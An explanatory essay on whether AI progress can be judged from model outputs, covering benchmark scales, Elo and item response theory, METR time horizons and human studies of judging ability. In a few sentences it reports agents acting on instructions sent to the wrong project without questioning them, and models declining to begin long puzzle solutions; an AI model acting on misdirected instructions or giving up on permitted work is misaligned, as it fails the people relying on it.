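# Could We Tell from Their Outputs Whether AI Models Are Getting Steadily Smarter?

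## The question and the argument behind it

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. Companies release a new generation every few months, and each release restarts a dispute about whether progress in artificial intelligence is speeding up, holding steady or petering out. Hardly anyone in that dispute can look inside the models. People judge them by their outputs, so it matters whether outputs are sufficient evidence.

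In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, a post of November 22, 2025, the software engineer Sean Goedecke put the difficulty as a thought experiment about three models from the company OpenAI: GPT-3.5 (2022), GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025). Suppose GPT-5 is as far above GPT-4 as GPT-4 was above GPT-3.5, and that later generations keep climbing at that rate. "Would we actually be able to tell?" Goedecke thinks that most people would not. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

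1. People easily see that someone is less able than they are.
2. People cannot easily see how far someone is above them.
3. AI models have passed the people who judge them, or are passing them now.
4. So steady improvement would feel like fast progress followed by a plateau.

An observer can recognize someone less able than themselves when that person misses the point or contradicts themselves, but greater ability is harder to detect. A more able person may confuse the observer, but so can nonsense, and a clever person who explains things well causes no confusion. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) shared a good example from a review of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. The reviewer, Theo Browne, told the model to make a new level for the video game Outer Wilds. Two hours later it stopped with a question for him about whether "r24's reviewer" wrote its clips to one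 video file or another, both with names in code. Browne blamed bad communication, and he may well be right, but a user who cannot follow the question cannot tell whether it is sensible or muddled.

Goedecke supports the third premise with his own impressions. He considers GPT-3.5 clearly less smart than most of the people who talked to it, GPT-4 about level with the average person, or a little ahead, in its best fields, and GPT-5, at least when it reasons at length, ahead of the average person in most fields. But nobody is average at everything, so the point at which a model overtakes someone must vary with the person and the subject. A testable consequence is that experts should go on seeing improvement in their own field after laymen have stopped seeing any. At least one experienced user did see improvement: Willison wrote in January 2026 that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both released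 late in 2025, felt to him like an inflection point, at which "much harder coding problems" suddenly opened up. He was judging the models by which problems they could now solve, not by how clever they seemed in conversation.

The argument also assumes, though the list leaves this out, that the observer has nothing better to go on than a personal impression. Goedecke makes this explicit by imagining a weak chess player who watches engines improve without any objective measure of their strength. He considers other ways to judge AI models and finds them inadequate. He distrusts test scores because the companies have too much at stake in them. Trying a model on real work does tell users something, but slowly, because they have to engage with the same problem to know whether the model's solution is any good. This is why his title mentions "months". Many people thought little of GPT-5 at its launch,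 and he needed about three months to conclude that it was very strong at long programming tasks. His argument therefore leaves open the possibility that people could eventually find out whether models are getting smarter.

If the argument works, a feeling that progress has stalled is worth very little as evidence. In terms of probability, the feeling shifts the odds between a real stall and steady progress by the ratio

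P(feeling | stall) / P(feeling | steady progress),

and Goedecke's conclusion amounts to putting that ratio close to 1. This is no comfort to optimists, because a plateau that a real stall would produce just as readily is no sign of hidden progress. Goedecke, in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, a post of 2026, accepts as much. He allows that the growth of "raw intelligence" may really have slowed, and does not see how anyone could know for sure. He does mention some indirect signs that another person is smarter. They may get better results over the long run, or often confuse the observer in situations where the observer later comes round to their view. Both signs take time to appear.

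Other writers had noticed earlier that progress was getting hard to see. TIME's *Why AI progress is increasingly invisible* argued that most people could not see the progress being made. It came out weeks after OpenAI announced its model o3, when several large newspapers were running headlines about a slowdown. Piper (2025), in *It’s getting harder to measure just how good AI is getting*, attributed this to improvement moving into specialised fields that casual observers never encounter. Goedecke, by contrast, argues that people can miss the improvement even when they look directly at it.

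In a footnote, Goedecke sets aside how to define "smart" and whether it is a single broad quality. He uses the word for whatever makes GPT-4 smarter than GPT-3.5, and takes that difference to be real even if nobody can say exactly what it is. This is enough to rank the two models, but not obviously enough to support the phrase "as far above", which requires smartness to be a quantity.

His 2026 post widens the gap by treating intelligence as only one of many traits behind what a model can do. His example is a study by Apple researchers, who gave models the Tower of Hanoi puzzle (moving a stack of disks from peg to peg) with different numbers of disks and scored their reasoning by the results. Goedecke reads the outputs as showing that the models failed because they realised the solution would take many hundreds of steps and declined to begin. The same models could easily write a program to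 carry out the steps. He concludes that they lacked persistence. If so, even the first premise is less certain than it looks, since a clear failure in the output need not mean that the model lacks the ability.

Goedecke also concedes that strong models still fail at some things and that examples are easy to find. Gostev, a speaker at the conference AI Engineer (2026), described one from his own work with agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves using software tools. He sometimes sends an instruction to an agent that is working on a different project, and the agent acts on it, where a human colleague would probably have asked whether he had the wrong window open. Such lapses are consistent with Goedecke's argument, which claims only that models are now "at least partly smarter" than the people judging them. But they mean that the plateau, if it comes, should come subject by subject.

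### Base models and finished products

Goedecke's supposition is specifically about base models, which matters because developers train a language model in two stages. The first, pretraining, produces a base model by training it to predict the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word) across an enormous body of text. Post-training is everything that comes after. It is largely reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants in this second stage. Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

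Reasoning models are also a product of post-training. They spend extra computing time working through a problem before they answer. Until GPT-5 came out, ChatGPT users had to choose between a reasoning model such as o3 and one that answered directly, according to Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*.

Users, then, never interact with the base model alone. Raschka (2026) argues in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training gives it access to that knowledge, and the harness, meaning the surrounding software and tools, lets it apply the knowledge. A better answer could come from any of these. For example, the base models of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well, yet GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of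 the gain to reinforcement learning.

The same seems to hold more widely. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose trained parameters anyone can download. He estimated that, among models whose base versions were equally good at prediction, scores on a broad index of capability still rose about half as fast as those of the best downloadable reasoning models overall. The estimate is quite uncertain (35% to 75%), and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

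In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) regards the other methods as mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. This view is compatible with the case of GPT-4o and o3 if reinforcement learning drew out something already present in the base model. A user can't tell whether it did by comparing the two products' answers.

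Taken literally, the supposition may be wrong even about its own example. Pachocki published figures for how well OpenAI's successive base models predict text, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. He infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. A change in how the company splits text into tokens may distort the comparison somewhat. But if the figures are roughly right, the base model improved little from GPT-4 to GPT-5, while the product improved substantially. Goedecke seems to have the product in mind, since he ranks GPT-5 by how it performs with reasoning turned on. His question is a good one whether it is about the base model or the product, but answering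 it would take different evidence in each case.

### Telling apart, ranking and measuring

"Being able to tell" covers three increasingly difficult tasks: detecting that two models differ, saying which is better, and saying by how much.

Willison regularly asks new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Goedecke imagines one model that gets the bird's feet onto the pedals and another that adds spokes to the wheels. The two drawings are visibly different, but it is hard to say which came from the better model, and nobody could say how much better it is.

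Differences between models are easy to detect because models vary in style as well as ability, and style can mislead an observer about which model is smarter. Goedecke admits that he would struggle to judge a model very smart if it talked like GPT-4o, although a very capable model could in principle talk that way.

The supposition itself is entirely about size. Write a, b and c for the abilities of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5. It then states that

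c − b = b − a.

An observer who ranks the three models perfectly knows only that a < b < c, which is true whether the second step was half or twice as large as the first. So people could pick out the better model at every new release and still have no idea whether progress was steady. They might also take their difficulty judging the size of the latest step as a sign that it was small, which is roughly the mistake Goedecke describes.

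### Four kinds of output

"Outputs" can also mean any of four things, and steady progress might be visible in one but not in another.

Goedecke's argument is mainly about text that a person reads and judges. The reader's ability limits how well they can judge such text, and the second premise applies fully.

This problem is smaller when answers are scored against a key. The scorer need not understand the answers, although someone had to write a correct key. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with known solutions or an automatic check, so different models' scores can be compared. But Goedecke points out that every new model arrives with strong benchmark scores, and that companies may train on material close to the test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do, also report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving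 rapidly* (2026) that the abilities they test are getting harder to measure.

Users can also look at practical results, such as whether a program runs or a customer's problem is solved. They can often recognise these without following how the model got there. Practical results can also differ from what test scores suggest. In February 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week with only tiny differences on the main benchmarks. The RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* says those differences didn't show which model to use, and people learned how the two differed by working with them, especially on long tasks.

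The fourth kind of output is the set of probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next word before it writes one. Users rarely see these. In Raschka's example, the model is given the first three words of "I really like chocolate", and we look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Repeating this across a long text that the model has not seen, and averaging the errors, gives its pretraining loss, where lower is better. No judge has to grade the output, because the text supplies the right answer. However, pretraining loss measures prediction, which Raschka distinguishes from success at tasks. Outsiders also depend on developers to publish it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 for 13 of its models going back to GPT-3.5, which it had measured on a fixed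 set of data from its own code.

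## What it means for models to be linearly smarter

"Linearly" implies a straight line on a graph, and Goedecke's supposition leaves both axes undefined. He imagines equal steps from one generation to the next, but the generations came out at uneven intervals. GPT-4 followed GPT-3.5 by little more than a year at most, and GPT-5 came almost two and a half years after GPT-4. If the two steps were equal, progress per year fell by about half or more. The horizontal axis is easy to define by specifying whether the steps are per generation or per year, but the vertical axis is much harder because it needs a unit of smartness.

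### Order and distance

The usual vocabulary for this comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. As Hand recounts in *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), Stevens classified scales by how we can change their numbers and still have a legitimate measurement, as when we convert inches to centimetres. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, we can make any change that keeps the order. On an interval scale, we can only multiply by a positive constant and add a constant, as when we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. On a ratio scale, such as length, zero means none of the quantity, and we can only multiply by a positive constant.

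These types differ in which comparisons make sense. The rise from 10°C to 20°C equals the rise from 20°C to 30°C, and the two rises are also equal in Fahrenheit. But 20°C is not "twice as hot" as 10°C, because the same temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit.

Goedecke's equation, c − b = b − a, requires ability to be measured on at least an interval scale. Suppose one person measures the abilities of three models as 1, 2 and 3. A second person, with equally good grounds, reports the squares of those numbers (1, 4 and 9), and a third reports the square roots (1, 1.41 and 1.73). All three rank the models in the same order, but the original numbers show steady progress, the squares show an acceleration (steps of 3 and then 5), and the square roots show a slowdown (steps of 0.41 and then 0.32). The only rescalings that preserve order and keep all equal steps equal have the form x → px + q,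 with p positive.

A ranking of models is enough to compare the sizes of two steps when one step contains the other. If o3 ranks between GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is bigger than the step from GPT-4 to o3. Goedecke's two steps are consecutive, so neither contains the other, and we can't tell from the ranking alone which is bigger.

Statisticians have long disliked Stevens's scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people still use his terms without addressing criticisms made when he proposed them. But the point about squares and square roots is arithmetic and holds whether or not one accepts the scheme.

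### Counting right answers

A benchmark score is the simplest candidate for the vertical axis:

score = correct answers / questions asked.

A raw test score counts right answers, so its unit is one question from that particular set. As a count it is a ratio scale, since 60 right answers are twice as many as 30. But when we use the count to measure something else, such as ability at mathematics, twice the score need not mean twice the ability. Stevens seems to have agreed, since his 1959 table, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces, lists raw scores as ordinal, next to the hardness of minerals.

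Figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, show that the choice of questions can change whether improvement seems to be slowing down or speeding up. OTIS Mock AIME imitates a difficult mathematics contest for American school students, and FrontierMath is much harder. On the contest questions GPT-4o scored 6%, o3 84% and GPT-5 91%. On FrontierMath the same three models scored 0%, 10% and 27%. The models rank in the same order on both tests, but the contest scores rose by 78 points and then by 7, which looks like a plateau, while the FrontierMath scores rose by 10 and then by 17, which looks like an acceleration. However good GPT-5 was, it could have gained at most 16 points over o3 on the contest questions. Similarly, a much weaker model than GPT-4o would also have scored 0% on FrontierMath, so that test can't measure the difference between them.

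### Odds of winning

Games offer a better unit. The Elo system, which began in chess, gives each player a rating S and predicts results from the difference between two ratings:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Sb − Sa)/400)).

The odds that A wins, P/(1 − P), are therefore 10^((Sa − Sb)/400). A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, and a 100-point lead means odds of about 1.8 to one, or a 64% chance of winning, whether the players are beginners or masters.

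Matches can partly test whether steps on an Elo scale are equal. If A beats B at odds of three to one, and B beats C at three to one, then A should beat C at nine to one. If this prediction keeps failing, the players don't fit on an Elo scale.

The same model has another form, called Bradley–Terry. Give each player a strength w = 10^(S/400), and the formula becomes

P(A wins) = wa / (wa + wb).

Strength is a ratio scale. A player with zero strength loses to everyone, and doubling a player's strength doubles their odds against every opponent. If a player's Elo rating rises by 100 points every year, the rating grows linearly while strength grows exponentially, by a factor of about 1.8 each year. Both descriptions are correct and predict the same results, so even a ratio scale does not settle whether progress is "linear".

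The unit also measures only how often one model beats another, not by how much. This matters little in a competitive game, where being good is more or less being likely to win, but most work isn't like that. If one model does better than another on 999 programming problems out of 1,000, the odds are 999 to one. But each losing program may have been one small bug away from success, so it would be odd to call the winner a thousand times better at programming.

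### Putting many tests on one scale

Item response theory (IRT) uses almost the same mathematics, with a test question in place of the opponent and a correct answer counted as a win. It is a statistical model that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Statisticians call this ability latent because nobody observes it directly. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluation needs an explicit theory of capability, treats average accuracy and latent ability as different theories. Readers can easily misread a claim about "capability" if it doesn't specify which one is meant.

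Epoch AI's version is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which treats a whole benchmark as if it were one question. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Their formula is

score = σ(a(C − D)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The link function σ, here the S-shaped logistic curve, converts a difference in capability, which can be any number, into a score between 0 and 1.

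With a slope of 1, a model one unit below a benchmark's difficulty should score 27%, and a model level with it 50%. Models one, two and three units above it should score 73%, 88% and 95%. A one-unit gain therefore adds 23 percentage points in the middle of the range and 7 near the top. This is how the formula compensates for saturation, the crowding together of scores near the top of a test.

Ho and colleagues found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they were not tested on the same benchmark, as long as scores from enough other models link their benchmarks.

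The scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because the differences stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves them unchanged. The researchers therefore had to choose a zero and a unit, and took both from WinoGrande, an older benchmark of common-sense reasoning. For the published index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Celsius and Fahrenheit also differ only in their zero and unit, so if the formula is right, the ECI is an interval scale like them.

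It is harder to say what one point on it means. Ho and colleagues suggest measuring against familiar models, with the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as the unit. On that measure, OpenAI's o1-mini is about half a unit above GPT-4. But they admit it is unclear how far we can trust our intuitions about the size of such jumps, which is close to Goedecke's worry.

### Hours of human work

METR starts instead from how long people need for a task. Its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then fits a curve for each model:

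P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how sharply the predicted chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and that chance is 50%.

The unit is a minute of skilled human work, mostly on software. It doesn't directly measure how long the model itself works, which is usually much less. "Half the time" applies across tasks, not to each task separately. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

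METR's formula has the same form as the ECI's, with the logarithm of h in place of capability and the logarithm of t in place of difficulty. METR reports h itself, in minutes, so a linear rise in the logarithm becomes exponential growth in h.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, released within a few months of each other, show how much the choice of scale matters. METR's estimates, after it corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March 2026, are 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to minutes, this 426-minute gain would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the update is still a large step, but it is only about 1.3 doublings (log2(719/293)), compared with about 6.4 doublings from GPT-4, at about 3.5 minutes, to Opus 4.5.

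The same is true of models other than Opus 4.6, because each time a quantity doubles, it gains as much as it had gained in total before. So anyone who treats minutes as a linear scale of capability has to accept that AI makes as much progress in each doubling as in its entire history up to then, and METR has been seeing doublings every few months.

The 719-minute estimate for Opus 4.6 is also uncertain. When METR (2026) tested its own modelling choices, it got 431 minutes using only its private tasks. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 35%. With the 431-minute estimate, and Opus 4.5 unchanged, the update would equal about half of all earlier progress in minutes, and would still be about half a doubling on a logarithmic scale.

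### The same models on different scales

Graphs of the ECI and of time horizon look very different. The ECI of the leading models climbs in something like a straight line, while their time horizons shoot upwards. Ho and colleagues found that the two graphs nearly coincide once one takes the logarithm of the time horizon. The fit had an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect, and gave the conversion

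time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58),

with C in the units they used before Epoch AI rescaled the index. On the published scale, a doubling of time horizon corresponded to roughly 5 points when the index came out. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports an even closer fit, with an R² above 0.99, between METR's results and a version of the index that Anthropic calculates with extra benchmarks of its own.

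The table shows where GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5 fall on each scale. The time horizons come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and predate the March correction. The last column divides the step from o3 to GPT-5 by the step from GPT-4o to o3, so steady progress from model to model would give 1.

| Scale | GPT-4o | o3 | GPT-5 | Later step ÷ earlier step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS Mock AIME, % correct | 6 | 84 | 91 | 0.09 |
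| FrontierMath, % correct | 0 | 10 | 27 | 1.7 |
| ECI, points | 129.1 | 144.3 | 149.6 | 0.35 |
| Time horizon, minutes | 5 | 121 | 214 | 0.8 |
| Time horizon, doublings since GPT-4o | 0 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 0.18 |

Every row ranks the models in the same order, but the relative sizes of the steps between them differ from row to row. Progress was almost steady when measured in minutes, but in doublings of the same minutes, the later step was less than a fifth of the earlier one. These ratios are rough, since METR's error bars for o3 (74 to 201 minutes) and GPT-5 (117 to 480) overlap, and Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in. Better data would narrow the ranges, but the ratio between the steps would still depend on whether they were measured in minutes or doublings.

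### Where the equal steps come from

Points on the ECI are supposed to be equal, but that equality comes from the link function, an S-curve that the researchers chose. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%. It fitted the scores just as well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864, so the scores give no good reason to prefer either curve. On the straight line, a rise from 50% to 60% on a benchmark takes the same gain in capability as a rise from 80% to 90%. On the S-curve with a slope of 1, the second rise takes about twice the gain of the first, 0.81 units against 0.41.

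This probably doesn't distort the broad shape of the ECI much, because most models have scores on several benchmarks, and a model near the ceiling on one is often mid-range on another. It could matter more for judging whether the latest release was a bigger step than the one before.

More data would not solve this problem. If we replace every capability C in the fitted model with e^C, do the same for every difficulty, and change the link function to take logarithms first, all the predicted scores stay the same. We could not use any set of scores to tell the two versions apart, but capabilities that rose in equal steps in the original rise in growing steps in the new one. The reason to prefer the original is its simpler formula, and it isn't obvious that this kind of simplicity is evidence about intelligence.

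The ECI also relies on every benchmark having an S-curve of the same shape, apart from shifting and stretching. If the shapes can differ without limit, the scores determine only the order of the models. This matters because people design new benchmarks to distinguish between the models of their day. If progress slowed while new tests got better at picking up small differences, scores could keep climbing as fast as before. The slope in the formula can correct for this, provided the curves share a shape. The same concern is part of a dispute about whether progress sped up in 2024.

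The choice of curve can even reverse the order of two results, as METR's analysis of Opus 4.6 showed. The analyst altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This is strictly better performance, but the estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, a few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower. Without those failures, the curve fell more steeply and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

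Even if these problems were solved and we had an interval scale for performance on test questions, it might not be an interval scale of capability. Typing speed is a ratio scale, and faster typists may on average make better secretaries, but that doesn't mean each extra word per minute adds the same amount of secretarial skill. We could still use test scores to rank models, because a higher score makes greater capability more likely. But equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability only if the relationship between the two is linear.

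Psychologists have had the same argument about people for much longer. Traditional IQ tests convert a person's rank among test-takers into a position on a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The step from 85 to 100 therefore equals the step from 130 to 145 by definition. Stevens's 1959 table lists standard scores, which include these IQs, as an interval scale, but with a question mark. The psychologist Joel Michell later extended this doubt to psychometrics as a whole. He argued that the field had mostly taken for granted that mental traits are quantities, when this is a hypothesis that needs testing. His challenge applies to AI with little change. A computer can fit a capability number to any table of scores, so having such a number is no evidence that capability comes in equal units.

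### Can the scales be defended?

Epoch AI says that the ECI is linear: in theory, a 10-point gain should be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about, such as time horizon, need not be linear in ECI points. This fairly answers the objection that usefulness must be growing explosively even though the index rises in a straight line. It is a weaker defence of the scale's spacing, because it relies on people's sense of which gains are equally impressive. If Goedecke's second premise is right, people lose that sense once models surpass them, so they could not use it to check the top of the scale.

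Ho and colleagues have better evidence that the index captures something real. They refitted it 100 times with random sets of benchmarks left out, and their estimate of yearly progress changed only moderately. The index also tracked time horizons better than most single benchmarks did. These are good reasons to trust it as a summary of many tests, but they don't show that the logistic curve gives the right spacing, since the refits all used that curve.

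A more ambitious defence uses the Rasch model, the simplest kind of IRT, in which every question has the same slope. Write θ for a model's ability and b for a question's difficulty. Then

ln(P/(1 − P)) = θ − b.

When we compare two models on the same question, b cancels out, so their log-odds differ by θa − θb on every question. Suppose model A's odds of success are three times model B's. On an easy question where B succeeds 75% of the time, A should succeed 90% of the time. On a hard one where B succeeds 10% of the time, A should succeed 25% of the time. Real models could easily deviate from this pattern, so we learn something when they fit it, just as we do when match results fit Elo ratings.

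This defence doesn't work for the ECI in its current form, because the ECI's benchmarks have different slopes, so the same gain in capability multiplies the odds of a correct answer more on some than on others. Researchers could try to keep only questions with matching slopes, which would give them an interval scale for ability on those questions. But they could still report odds instead of log-odds, which would turn equal steps into equal ratios, as converting Elo ratings to Bradley–Terry strengths does.

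It is also a little strange to derive distances from odds, because the distances then depend on models making random slips. Without those slips, each model would pass every question below its level and fail every question above it, and we could learn only order from the answers.

Perhaps we should choose a scale for its practical consequences instead of looking for the true one. A company that pays for work by the hour has good reason to care about hours, and it might find the jump to Opus 4.6 enormous. But doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation, according to METR's post on the metric's limitations (METR, 2026). The model may need help half as often, but its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take people longer to sort out. Some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Time horizons for operating a computer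 by sight were also 40 to 100 times shorter than for software work, so a one-hour horizon on one kind of work does not imply a one-hour horizon on another.

The amount a company would pay to move from one model to the next is a more direct measure, and it has a familiar unit, money. But it depends on what competitors charge and on whether the company has reorganised its work to use the better model, and neither of these is a fact about how smart the model is.

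Goedecke's supposition therefore needs a scale before anyone can test it. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may be as large as the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on one scale, such as ECI points, but not on others, such as minutes of time horizon or the odds of winning blind comparisons. Forecasts need a scale too. Steady gains in ECI points correspond roughly to exponential growth in minutes, so someone who expects linear progress and someone who expects exponential progress may be predicting the same models.

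## Why ability above the observer's own is hard to see

Even without a scale, people might notice that each new model is better than the last, but if Goedecke is right, this becomes difficult once the models are more capable than they are. A simple explanation is that people judge a model largely by the mistakes they catch, and they catch only those they are able to recognise.

### Counting the errors that people notice

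Suppose a test has ten questions, with difficulties from 1 to 10. Five generations of models have abilities of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Each model correctly answers every question up to its own level and gets the rest wrong. The observer recognises errors on questions up to difficulty 5, and any answer to a harder question looks fine to them.

The first generation fails questions 3 to 10. The observer notices three of these eight errors, on questions 3, 4 and 5. The second generation makes six errors, and the observer notices only the one on question 5. In later generations, every error is on a question too hard for the observer to mark.

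| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| True errors | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Errors noticed, if the observer recognises them up to difficulty 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Errors noticed, if the observer recognises them up to difficulty 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If a is the model's ability and r is the hardest question on which the observer can recognise an error, then

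true errors = 10 − a, and noticed errors = max(0, r − a).

The true number of errors falls by two with each generation, so by this count progress is steady. But the observer sees a large improvement, then a smaller one, then none. From the third generation on, the models look perfect to the observer, although the third still gets four in ten questions wrong.

The bottom row describes an observer who can answer questions only up to difficulty 5 but can recognise errors up to difficulty 8. People are often better at recognising errors than at avoiding them. For example, a reader can spot a gap in a proof that they could never have written. This observer sees one more generation of progress before reaching the same plateau. The plateau also comes with less warning, because the number of errors they notice falls by two three times in a row and then stops falling.

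### Changing the assumptions

The example assumes one observer, a fixed set of questions, no outside check on the answers, and ability that can be ranked on a single scale. Some of these assumptions matter much more than others.

Adding observers helps if one of them is a specialist and the others know to listen to that person. A specialist who recognises errors up to difficulty 9 would notice 7, 5, 3, 1 and 0 errors, and so would see progress right up to the last generation. But if nine people with a limit of 5 and one such specialist report how many errors they noticed, their averages are 3.4, 1.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, which looks much like the original plateau. Dunning (2015) similarly warns in *On Identifying Human Capital*, a review of research on how people judge expertise, that the "wisdom of crowds" can mislead when too few people can identify the best idea.

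Asking harder questions is of limited help. Suppose a user can mark answers only up to difficulty 5 and always asks each new model something slightly beyond its ability. Up to that level, the user keeps catching errors and may conclude that nothing has changed, unless they track how hard their questions have become. Above it, the user can still ask harder questions but can no longer mark the answers.

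An outside check makes the most difference. With an answer key, the observer can see which answers are actually wrong, so the plateau appears only once a model answers everything correctly.

The remaining assumption, that ability lies on a single scale, is the least realistic of the four. Research on how people judge each other helps to show what happens without it.

### Marking other people's tests

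*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) is best known for the finding that people who do badly on a test tend to overestimate how well they did. The paper also describes an experiment on judging other people, which is more relevant here.

Researchers gave 84 students at Cornell University a 20-question grammar test. Each question showed a sentence with one part underlined, and the students had to say whether that part was correct or pick a better wording. Some weeks later, they invited back the bottom quarter (17 students) and the top quarter (19 students). Each of these students marked five other students' tests, estimating how many answers were right.

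The strong students were much better at this. The correlation between the marks they gave and the true scores averaged .66, against .37 for the weak students. Over the five tests, the strong students' marks were off by an average of about 1.8 questions per test and the weak students' by about 3.5. The weak students then looked at their own tests again and did not lower their opinion of themselves, even though most of the work they had just read was better than their own.

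This supports the idea that judging work takes some of the ability needed to do it. The study is small, though, and carelessness could explain part of the result, since a student who rushes a test may also rush the marking. The comparison is also uneven, because the weak students were mostly marking work better than their own, while the strong students were mostly marking work worse than theirs. The weak students had averaged 9.2 correct answers, the strong students 16.4, and the whole group 13.3. The experiment therefore can't show whether strong students would have the same trouble marking the work of someone far above them.

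Kruger and Dunning hold that the knowledge needed to give a right answer is the same knowledge needed to recognise one. This is nearly true by design in their grammar test, because each question already asked students to spot an error. But with much of what people ask AI models to write, a reader can often check a quotation, run a program or notice a contradiction without being able to produce the text. The bottom row of the table is probably a better guide to judging such text than the row above it.

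In SmartPlanet's interview *Q&A*, Dunning described a later study of how people judge work better than their own. His team asked people to estimate other students' scores on a 20-question logic test. They were accurate about a student who got 4 questions right, but on average they estimated that a student who got all 20 right had scored only 12 or 13. Offering them up to $50 for correct estimates made no difference. Dunning gave no sample sizes in the interview, so this is weaker evidence than the grammar study, but it closely matches Goedecke's first two premises.

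Random marking mistakes alone would not produce this pattern. They would lower the perfect score, but they would also raise the score of 4, because a judge could mistakenly accept any of the 16 wrong answers. Dunning's explanation is that judges mark a right answer as wrong when it differs from their own. This also explains why weak work is easy to judge. If the judge and the student get a question wrong in different ways, the judge still correctly marks the student's answer as wrong, so the judge's ignorance causes marking errors mainly when the student is right.

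In a similar 20-question logic test that Kruger and Dunning gave in 1999, students averaged 12.9 correct answers. A judge at that level who graded by counting the answers that matched their own would give a perfect test about 13 out of 20.

The observer in the table never makes this mistake, because they accept any answer they can't mark. Suppose they instead have their own wrong answers to questions 6 to 10 and reject any answer that differs. If the models' wrong answers also differ from the observer's, the five generations appear to make 8, 6, 5, 5 and 5 errors. The number of errors still levels off, but the last three generations now look mediocre instead of perfect.

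The observer could even rank the best model last. Suppose that questions 6 to 10 have popular wrong answers, and that both the observer and the weaker models give them. The observer then accepts the weaker models' mistakes and rejects the stronger models' correct answers. Across the five generations, the observer counts 3, 1, 1, 3 and 5 errors, so the last generation, which makes none, looks the worst. Real users probably defer to a model on some subjects and insist on their own view in others.

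### Judging people from known results

In these experiments, the judge has to work out which answers are right and then use that to estimate how able the person is. Researchers in Paris have tested the second step alone and found that people are surprisingly good at it.

In *Using the Nested Structure of Knowledge to Infer What Others Know*, Dubourg, Dheilly and colleagues (2025) told each of 848 American adults that someone had correctly answered one trivia question about superheroes, American history or astronomy. The participant then guessed which of 14 other questions on the same theme that person had answered correctly. About 49% of participants came within two points of the right total, compared with 23% expected by chance. The least knowledgeable 30% did almost as well, at 46%, even though those tested on American history could answer only one question in 15 themselves.

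Participants could do this because people who know rare facts usually know the common ones too. Someone who can name an obscure astronomer can probably also name the largest planet. So a participant needs only a rough idea of how rare a piece of knowledge is, and people often have that even in subjects they know little about.

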